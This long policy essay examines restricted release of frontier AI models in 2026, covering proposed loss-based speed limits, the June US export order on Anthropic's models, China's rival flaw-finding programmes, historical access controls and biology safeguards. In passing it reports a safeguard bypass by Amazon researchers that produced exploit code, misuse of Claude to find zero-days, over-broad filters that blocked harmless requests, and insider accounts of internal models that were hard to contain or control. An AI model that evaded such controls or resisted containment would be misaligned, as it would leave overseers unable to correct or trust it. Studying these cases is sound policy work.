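Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), welcoming the idea and publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, "responding in kind". This is a much clearer case of one company responding to another than GPT-5.4-Cyber, and Anthropic responded by sharing information that companies normally guard.

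Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gives his figures. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

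Kaplan also thinks a company could get round the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model stays as good. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Its perplexity is then infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice anything so crude but worry about subtler versions.

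Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another point from the same reply, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Those methods would create another overhang, and Larsen and colleagues would limit research on them too.

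Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. A simple limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily prepare a shared test text.

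Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He would combine these measures with Amodei's proposal that a company wait for a period after training a new model before using it to develop stronger ones. This would close the gap left by restricted release. A limit on computing power would be a poor substitute, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, many far fewer.

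The two companies disagree less than these objections suggest. Pachocki had already proposed combining perplexity with other measurements and listed progress outside pretraining among the problems. Larsen and colleagues favour stronger measures but think even a simple limit on perplexity would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

The companies have not agreed on the limit itself. As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where it should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Each company also has an interest in how the limit is measured, because that affects who has to stop first. Karpf's objection also applies, since a company that is ahead may benefit from a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind.

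Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff, so they can verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor its measurements. If OpenAI accepted the same arrangement, the evaluators could tell it whether Anthropic had kept to a limit. They could report a breach, but the company or a government would still have to stop it.

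## Whether restricted release drives competition between states

Anthropic and OpenAI compete mainly for customers, but withholding a model can also alarm governments whose agencies and companies may not use it. The argument that restricted release feeds an arms race between states has four premises:

1. A rival state sees a withheld model as a weapon.
2. The rival can't check that the people who have the model use it only for defence.
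3. The rival builds a model of its own in response.
4. The first state reacts to that in turn.

China is the main rival in this argument because Anthropic's terms bar Chinese-controlled companies from its programme. For part of June 2026 the US government also shut out its allies, which allows a comparison of how China and several of those allies responded.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking AI developers to let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that compliance was voluntary and that lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government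 had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the government's concern in any detail.

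The US government's general reason was a fear that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He relied on a 2018 law on exports of emerging technologies, and one expert said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that the power applied, because foreign customers use a model over the internet and export rules don't control remote access.

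The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating an exploit for one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. These tests come from the company whose product the government had stopped, but if they are right, the bypass gave foreign spies no new capability.

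The order did not cover Mythos Preview, an older model that about 200 organisations had been using. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos among those that still had access a week after the order.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU agency to get Mythos. Accounts differ on whether ENISA ever used the model. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes an offer that had not been fulfilled when the order came, but its later article *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations that lost access. The EU then had to negotiate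 with the White House over a private company's product. Britain asked for an exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance".

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an article objecting that the order restricted access by nationality rather than threat. The order allowed an American criminal to keep using the models but barred a French or British engineer protecting a power grid. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

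On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reports that there were about 100 of them, and Chatham House noted that all were American. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* pointed out that his letter did not mention Fable 5.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to the German broadcaster DW. Foreign members of Glasswing had to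 wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government.

### A weapon in someone else's hands

On 24 June, while the order was in force, Zhou Hongyi called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a conference in Beijing. Zhou founded 360, one of China's largest security companies. According to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026), he complained that American organisations could use Mythos to search Chinese systems for flaws, while Chinese organisations could not look at it. He wanted China to have an equivalent, so that each side would deter the other.

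It is unclear whether exclusion or the model's power worried Zhou more. According to Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026), he did not base the nuclear label on the model's capabilities. But in the translation used by The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, he applied it to Mythos's ability to find flaws and build attacks on its own. He was also announcing a rival product that day, which gave him a reason to make the threat sound large.

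Chen Yixin, who runs China's Ministry of State Security, is a more important source. In September he wrote in the journal of China's internet regulator that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He thought such capabilities posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, but Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, points out that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Hacking was only one of the six dangers Chen listed, and the first was AI's threat to the country's political system.

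Chen may have chosen GPT-5.5-Cyber because he was worried about what selected Americans are allowed to do, since it differs from the public GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing less. He may also have chosen it because "Cyber" in the name made it the obvious pick. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) had reported in August that Chinese officials privately feared someone would turn Mythos into an offensive weapon. The first premise is well supported.

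The nuclear comparison is poor. A country can display a missile and still be able to use it, but if it reveals a software flaw to threaten another country, the target can patch the flaw. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, makes a related point in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. He thinks a model like Mythos might add to a country's status, but would mostly help it spy and prepare quietly. A government that wanted the model for attack would keep it secret so that nobody looked for the same flaws. By that reasoning, Anthropic's publicity is a sign of defensive intent, but China also learned from it that there was something to match.

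### How the US government decides whether to report a flaw

The second premise is about trust, and a government that also collects software flaws for its own use is harder to trust. The US National Security Agency (NSA) can use an unpatched flaw in a phone to read a foreign official's messages, but the flaw also endangers every American who owns the same model.

The US government weighs these interests in its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2010. The White House revived it in 2014, after a review that followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance. Under rules the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the vendor submits it to a board of officials from intelligence, security and economic departments. The board considers how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the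 flaw, and how useful it would be for spying or law enforcement. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the vendor, normally within days. Otherwise the agency may keep the flaw secret and use it, and the board reviews the decision each year. The rules allow exceptions, for example where an agreement with a company or a foreign partner forbids disclosure.

Buchanan describes Glasswing as one of the first attempts by a private company to work out a process of this kind. It only partly resembles the government's process, in which a board chooses between repairing a flaw and exploiting it. Anthropic's stated aim is always repair, so it chooses whom to tell and in what order. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official who took part in the same discussion, said the government's process works well only when vendors act quickly on reports. Anthropic has since had trouble getting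 vendors to act quickly on its own reports.

AI makes it riskier for an agency to keep a flaw secret, because others are more likely to find it. RAND estimates that 5.7% of such flaws are rediscovered each year. At that rate, an agency that keeps 100 flaws would still have about 97 to itself after six months. If others found half of the remaining flaws every month, it would have fewer than two. Faster rediscovery strengthens the case for telling vendors, but it also gives an agency a reason to use a flaw at once, before it loses its value.

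A patch doesn't necessarily remove an intruder who is already inside. Buchanan expects a state with a model like Mythos to break in quietly and stay, so even a head start of a few months could give a spy agency access that lasts for years.

### What intelligence use does to the defensive claim

Chatham House wrote in July that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The report is second-hand and gives no details of the operations or the terms. If it is true, the claim that access is defensive holds for Glasswing but not for everyone who has the model.

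The programme could still be what Anthropic says it is. Microsoft's repairs to Windows protect people whatever the NSA does with its own access. But a Chinese official can't inspect either use and has to plan for the worse one. Jervis's distinction between defensive and offensive weapons is of little help when the same model can be used for both purposes and outsiders see only the patches.

US policy has also made it harder for Anthropic to reassure foreign governments. Earlier in the year the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. On 5 June a presidential directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Foreign governments therefore have little reason to rely on limits set by an American company.

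The settlement that ended the June order brought Anthropic and the security agencies closer together. The company promised designated government partners expanded access to important new models, and their safeguards, before release. It also agreed to join a government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities created under the 2 June executive order. A clearinghouse can warn many defenders at once, but if agencies that carry out attacks see the flaws before vendors fix them, those agencies could exploit them. A public rule against exploiting any flaw submitted for repair would answer part of the second premise, although foreigners would still have to believe that the agencies followed it.

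Americans have at least as much reason to distrust China's programmes. Chinese vendors must report flaws to a ministry, and 360 has passed 250,000 to regulators over the years, according to *让Agent挖漏洞* (李, 2026). Beijing has not published an equivalent of the American process for deciding what happens to such flaws.

### China's own restricted programme

Zhou announced Tulongfeng, a system that searches for flaws automatically, on 24 June. He said Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind the best Western ones and that China could not wait for them to catch up. Tulongfeng makes up some of the difference by using many AI agents that work together. They choose the parts of a program most open to attack, follow data from file to file, write an exploit and test it in an isolated environment. This lets them report only flaws they have confirmed.

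Zhou Hongyi said 360's AI tool matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding flaws and beat it in some respects. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports that the tool has found 3,432 flaws, 105 of them confirmed by Chinese regulators. The Decoder found no independent tests that could verify this. One of 360's earlier claims is also in doubt. According to it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning*, Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with discovering a Windows flaw that 360 said its AI had found.

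Another Chinese company, Tencent, has better evidence. Tencent (2026) reported that its own agent completed 1,265 of 1,506 tasks, or 84.0%, on CyberGym, a public test in which an agent has to write an input that triggers an assigned flaw. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in Anthropic's tests, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Tencent first measured 85.1%, but lowered the figure after discussions with CyberGym's team showed that part of the run had used feedback in a way that broke the test's rules. The scores do not show that Tencent's agent equals Mythos in practice, because the two companies may have set up the test differently and because triggering a flaw that someone has already described is easier than discovering one.

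Zhou also copied how Anthropic released its model. Under the Rock Shield (磐石之盾) plan, 360 is giving Tulongfeng and a companion defence system first to critical infrastructure operators and selected Chinese technology firms. The first members include the operating system makers UnionTech and Kylin and the processor makers Hygon and Phytium. Zhou presented the plan as China's answer to Glasswing. This is the best evidence that Glasswing, and not just Mythos's abilities, influenced a Chinese company's actions.

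But it is much weaker evidence that Glasswing caused 360 to build the system. Li describes Tulongfeng as the product of two years' work, so the company began long before Mythos was publicly known. SecurityWeek reports that 360 was making claims about flaw-finding AI in the weeks around Anthropic's announcement. There are also signs of older state projects. Martin mentions leaked documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to support them.

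Defenders of restricted release can fairly reply that China was building such models anyway, but exclusion may still have made the work more urgent or easier to fund. In Richardson's terms, China already had its own reasons to arm, and the dispute is about how much it also responds to its rival.

### Has the United States reacted in turn?

Many Americans want to keep their country's lead in AI. Chatham House says the US administration fears losing its competitive edge over China. Buchanan expects chip export controls to limit for a while who else can have a model like Mythos, because it seems to need so much computing power. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, compared the moment to the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Mallett says US lawmakers were concerned after researchers claimed in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 found flaws as well as Mythos did. However, AISI and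 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be closer to Opus 4.6.

Wanting to stay ahead isn't in itself a reaction to a Chinese build-up, and the dates in June fit the fourth premise badly. The Commerce Department issued its order 12 days before Zhou's speech, after an American company found a bypass. It began to loosen the order two days after the speech and lifted it four days later. Zhou had said that Washington wanted an "absolute monopoly" over the capability, but the public version was soon back on sale around the world. The two governments had also agreed in May to reopen their talks on AI safety, suspended since 2024. A reaction could still appear in military budgets or secret programmes, where it would take longer to see.

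On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover installing restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

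The Chinese draft works almost in the opposite way to the June order, though it may look like retaliation because it came a month after Chen criticised foreign export controls. Lutnick cut foreigners off from using models that stayed on American-controlled computers. The draft tries to keep the technology itself in China but leaves that kind of remote use unrestricted. It would not withdraw GLM-5.3, which anyone can already download. Its main effect on security may come later, if it makes Chinese developers more hesitant to publish their next models.

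### Patches cross borders, and so do criminals

A patch for Windows, Firefox or Linux protects users in Shanghai as well as in Chicago. When a Glasswing member fixes a flaw, the NSA loses a way into foreign computers that run the same software. Missiles don't protect the other side in this way, which is the best reason to doubt that Glasswing is an arms build-up. The 13 firms Mosk studied each published about 36 more flaws a month, and many of the fixes will have reached Chinese customers.

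The benefit is uneven, though, because Glasswing's partners have little reason to search software used mainly in China. Kylin and UnionTech build their systems on Linux, so they benefit from fixes to its shared code, but nobody at Apple or Microsoft is checking the code the two Chinese firms have added. Zhou's plan starts with firms like these, so it makes sense as defence regardless of his views on deterrence.

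Open release would remove the complaint about exclusion, but it would also give the model to criminals, who attack Chinese companies too. Exclusion is already imperfect. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

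There are options between Glasswing and open release. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recommends that countries without access share threat information, form rapid-response teams and set up emergency channels to governments and companies. It also notes that OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model. Giving Chinese firms access would be much harder, since the US government most fears use by Chinese military intelligence. But Chinese vendors don't need the model to fix their products. Anthropic could search widely used Chinese open-source software and report the flaws privately, which would help users without giving vendors the means to find more flaws.

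### Restriction or capability?

On 7 April the world learned that Mythos Preview could build exploits on its own and that most countries could not get access to it. Anything a government did next might be a response to either fact. Separating their effects requires events that changed only a country's access to models or only what models could do.

| Event | What changed | What a strong response would suggest |
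|---|---|---|
| Mythos announcement, 7 April | Known capability, and who was excluded | Either cause |
| US order, 12 June | Allies lost access; the models stayed the same | Restriction matters |
| Return of Fable 5, 1 July | Access came back; the model was nearly the same | Restriction mattered, if rival projects then slowed |
| GLM-5.3, August | A capability became available to everyone | Capability matters |

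The June order comes closest to a clean test of whether restriction itself drives competition, and its effects were clearest among allies. Europeans had known about Mythos for two months, so their new demands for independence were a reaction to losing access rather than to a new capability. French politicians called for faster support for Mistral, the leading European AI developer. Gabriel Attal, a former prime minister, declared that "the AI wars have started", and a Commission spokesperson said the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. These were only statements, however, and they were made in response to a government that had sorted users by nationality overnight. A company that admits foreign defenders on published criteria might not provoke the same response.

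The test is weaker for China because Chinese firms had no authorised access to lose. Zhou used the order to support his case, but he had a product ready and would have announced it anyway.

Plans and budgets would be better evidence. The third premise would be much stronger if Chinese spending on flaw-finding models rose sharply after April and internal documents gave exclusion from Glasswing as the reason. It would be stronger still if spending rose less on AI capabilities that American companies offer to everyone. If China invests just as heavily in those, its desire for the capability is enough to explain its spending on flaw-finding models.

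## What is new, and which older controls come closer

People who think restricted release fits neither the disclosure comparison nor the arms-race comparison well often conclude that it is something new. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, calls it "new institutional territory". She thinks the leading AI companies neither build what a government specifies, as defence contractors do, nor sell products and manage their liability, as ordinary technology firms do.

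Four features might justify calling restricted release new. The developer can measure, monitor and cut off each customer's use. It sells access to a hazard that it created and otherwise withholds. It offers the same model in a safer and a more dangerous form, and it receives data on how customers use both. Each feature has a precedent, but older controls rarely combine them.

### Shevlane's structured access

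The idea is older than the 2026 programmes. Toby Shevlane, who with Dafoe had questioned the disclosure comparison in 2020, set it out in *Structured access* (2022). He proposed that developers let people use an AI system without giving them a copy. The developer has to limit what users can do and stop them from removing those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. Both are easier when the model runs on the developer's computers.

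Shevlane pointed out that a model is a tool as well as information, so its owner can let others use it without handing it over. Earlier debates had treated models only as information, to publish or keep secret. He compared this kind of access to DNA synthesis, where a supplier can check a laboratory's order for dangerous sequences, and to alcohol sales. A shop checks the buyer's age once and has no control over what happens to the bottle, whereas an AI developer can check every request.

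His main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that customers used over the internet. OpenAI banned some uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects, they can no longer reverse them. A developer that has kept the only copy of a model can still withdraw it after seeing its effects.

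GPT-3's rules mostly distinguished between uses, whereas the 2026 programmes also distinguish between users.

### Precedents for the four features

The drug thalidomide offers a close precedent for a company that makes, sells and restricts a hazard. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. US regulators approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, on condition that its maker, Celgene, register every prescriber, pharmacy and patient. Pharmacies could dispense no more than a 28-day supply, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. Celgene measured use, collected data and decided which pharmacies could take part, and Anthropic plays a similar role with Mythos.

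The thalidomide programme also gave Celgene a way to keep out competitors. Makers of generic drugs complained that Celgene cited safety when it refused to sell them the samples they needed to develop their own versions. In 2019 Congress gave these makers a right to sue for samples.

Selling one product in two strengths also has a precedent. In the 1990s, US export rules led Netscape to offer its web browser with strong encryption to Americans and much weaker encryption to most foreigners. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but a lot of software continued to support the weak encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers into using it. The comparison is imperfect because the weaker browser endangered its own users, while the filters on Anthropic's public Fable models are meant to protect other people.

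Security firms have also long sold attack tools to vetted customers. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a program for simulating intrusions, check who buys it, but criminals have used stolen copies for years, and the makers cannot switch those copies off. An AI company, by contrast, can cut off a customer's access at once, as long as nobody has copied the model's parameters.

Online services have collected usage data for decades, but the records of a restricted model are unusually sensitive because they can contain unpatched flaws or a drug company's unpublished research. Anthropic is reducing how much of this it sees, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a system in which business customers keep the records in cloud storage they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects their secrets, but it also means that the first people to review an employee's conduct work for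 the same company.

Such close control over such a general ability seems to have no precedent. Celgene restricted one drug with known effects, whereas Anthropic can change what millions of people may do with a model by adjusting a filter. It tightened Fable 5's security filters in July and loosened its biology filters in August.

### Four older controls

The table applies the five questions from the beginning to restricted release and four older controls.

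| Control | What does it withhold? | Who gains? | Who learns what, and when? | What ends it? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | A model, or its dangerous abilities | Users of repaired software, admitted firms, the developer | Members learn of flaws early; the developer can monitor members | Better safeguards, or a rival's equal model | Mostly the developer |
| Licence for a pathogen or drug | Dangerous material | The public, licensed users | The regulator knows who holds it; much of the science is public | Usually nothing, though a holder can lose its licence | A public agency |
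| Export control | Goods, software or technical data | The exporting state and its allies | Officials see applications; rivals learn what they can't buy | A policy change, or a foreign substitute | The exporting government |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons | Most states, and especially the five that may keep them | Inspectors check states without the weapons | Disarmament, with no date | The states that join |
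| Quarantine | Freedom of movement | People not yet exposed | Usually everyone, at once | The end of the infectious period | A health authority |

Licensing is the older control most like the current tiers. A US laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus must register with the government, submit its staff for FBI checks, accept inspections and report any loss or release. Anthropic's higher tiers involve similar checks. But unlike the laboratory's regulator, Anthropic sells the product it restricts. The regulator's rules also bind every laboratory in the country, whereas an applicant Anthropic rejects may be able to get a similar model elsewhere.

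Export controls restrict access by country, as the US government's June order on Anthropic's models did. Such rules can hurt defenders. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 states on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added software for breaking into computers to its control lists. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign vendor about a flaw. The members exempted vulnerability disclosure in 2017.

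The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the five members that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, while all the others promise not to acquire any. In return, the others get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. Restricted release similarly gives excluded countries the patches and the public models, but they never agreed to the arrangement, and nobody has promised them that it will end.

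Inspection is one-sided in both cases. The treaty requires inspections in the states without nuclear weapons but not in the five that have them, and AI companies monitor their customers far more closely than outsiders monitor the companies. The treaty has a practical advantage because a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can count, whereas anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them for almost nothing.

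### Quarantine and what to do with the time

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) compares restricted release to quarantine. During the Covid-19 pandemic, cases arrived faster than hospitals could treat them, and lockdowns gave people time to develop, make and distribute vaccines. AI models now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and restriction gives people time to patch them. The paper borrows the term *adaptation buffer* from other researchers for the period between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability and its wide availability, when society can prepare.

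Lockdown is a closer comparison than quarantine in the strict sense. Quarantine ends on a known schedule, because an exposed person who stays healthy for long enough is no longer a danger, whereas a model's ability to find flaws does not wear off. A lockdown, like restricted release, makes sense only if people use the time to prepare. Ee and Kraprayoon give China as a warning. Its zero-Covid policy held the virus back for about two years, but its vaccines were less effective than the best Western ones, and many vulnerable old people had not taken them. A wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

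They had already coined the term *differential access* in 2025 for a strategy of shaping who gets AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It has three approaches:

- *Promote access* suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases them openly or actively helps chosen defenders to adopt them.
- *Manage access* suits the middle of the range. The developer sets up tiers, giving more to defenders who are important and can keep the model secure.
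- *Deny by default* is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as a system that would let a criminal gang attack like a well-resourced state. Only a few defenders get access, and in the extreme case the developer or a government runs the model for them.

To choose between them, a developer first rates the model's skill in each area of cybersecurity, on a scale from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. The highest rating becomes the model's overall rating, so a model that is exceptional at writing exploits but mediocre at most other things counts as exceptional. The developer then considers which defenders matter most and whether they could use the model safely.

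Anthropic has used all three approaches. Glasswing in April was close to deny by default, the tiers Anthropic introduced in October are managed access, and its free scans for open-source projects promote access.

The neediest organisations need more than access. A water utility with no security staff can't do much with a model and some free credits. Ee and Kraprayoon wanted a government-backed effort to decide who needs help first, turn models into usable tools and send engineers to install them. One US programme is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. The developers test these tools on simulated hospitals. In October, Anthropic decided to provide infrastructure operators with engineers, which goes some way towards what Ee and Kraprayoon wanted.

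They also acknowledged that a buffer delays useful products, makes a developer's claims harder to check and divides organisations into AI "haves and have-nots". Even so, they expected buffers to become important in other fields, including biology, and thought adaptation there would probably be similar.

### Biology, where there is no patch

Both leading companies already restrict access to biological capabilities. OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, on 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the model was at first available only to approved business customers in the United States. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved staff. Early customers included Amgen and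 Moderna. OpenAI later opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide and set prices to take effect on 5 October.

OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services through its separate *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access, as a licensing agency would.

GPT-Rosalind is only a little better than OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.5, on several of the company's tests. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports scores of 27.5% against 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, 21.6% against 20.4% in genomics, and 63.2% against 55.8% in predicting how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result. These tests measure skill at useful research rather than danger, but the scores suggest that much of the skill is already in the general model, so the safeguards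 on that model probably matter more than the list of approved Rosalind customers.

Anthropic restricts what each user may do in biology instead of building a separate biology model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 at first blocked so many harmless questions that the company cut its biology interventions by about 85% in August, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The change mainly helped people asking about medicine or elementary biology. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that the Fable models still block professional biology and drug development, so those researchers are left with its less capable Opus models. Scientists in the Life Sciences Verification Program can use Mythos 5.1 for such work. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government, and the model was at first available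 only to US organisations.

The restriction keeps a valuable tool from researchers. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in developing many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. On three targets, including a protein from the deadly Nipah virus, the best designs attached about ten times as strongly as the best entries in a public competition. The Nipah comparison leaves out one competition entry, aimed at a different part of the protein, that did about as well as Anthropic's best design.

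Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Experts tried to get dangerous help from it, and biologists were paired with AI specialists in an exercise to see whether the model could match human experts. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the company's next risk level.

A head start helps defenders much less in biology than in software. OpenAI notes that a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to go from target discovery to US approval. If open-weight models lagged by four to six and a half months in biology, as they do in cybersecurity, that delay would cover 3% to 5% of even the ten-year figure. Development can be faster in an emergency. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. But unlike those vaccine makers, defenders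 preparing for a possible attack don't know which virus they would face.

They can still prepare defences that work against many diseases. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* lists faster medical countermeasures, earlier warning systems, and better diagnostics and response among its aims. According to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI began offering GPT-Rosalind in May to trusted developers of such defences and to selected US government and allied partners. An early-warning system would also help in a natural outbreak, so the work is worth doing even if the head start is short. But it reduces the danger gradually, with no equivalent of the day when most users have installed a software patch.

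Suppose defenders need five years on average to put good protections in place, and attackers need six and a half months to get an equal model. By Commey's formula, even a restriction with no time limit would then succeed only about 10% of the time. That estimate is too low if attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill. If obtaining everything takes them five years on average, the chance rises to 50%. The numbers are invented, but the comparison illustrates why control over physical materials matters so much in biology. A DNA supplier that screens its orders can stop an attacker whichever AI model the attacker used.

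It is also unclear what should end the restriction. Neither company has named a vaccine, a warning system or any other defence that would make general release safe, and both can keep admitting more scientists without ever opening these abilities to the public. Such an open-ended restriction would be strange for a disclosure embargo but is normal for pathogen licensing, which nobody expects to end because the public has become immune. Ee and Kraprayoon's buffer therefore seems to fit biology less well than software.

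The evidence on how well companies carry out such controls is mixed. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company disclosed this itself and lowered the assessment it had published in February. The figure counts all of these exchanges, whether or not they were dangerous. Still, restricting public use is less reassuring if the same filters can be off elsewhere for most of a year.

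Anthropic also has a commercial interest in biology. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that the company had moved from computer evaluations to laboratory work and wanted to find treatments for rare diseases. The company helps decide which drug researchers may use its best model while running its own drug programme, the same position that made Celgene's rivals suspicious.

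### Models that stay inside the company

A company can go further and give no outsider access. In software, this loses the main benefit of restricted release, because the model then finds flaws for defenders only if its developer runs the searches. Outsiders also learn very little about the model. Rosen and Covino point out in *After Mythos* that companies usually use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them. Testing of these models is voluntary and uneven, and the US government's agreements with developers seem to cover only models meant for the public. Rosen and Covino also consider most leading developers vulnerable to theft by highly capable states and criminals.

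This became a pressing issue in November. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The report relies on insiders' accounts. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

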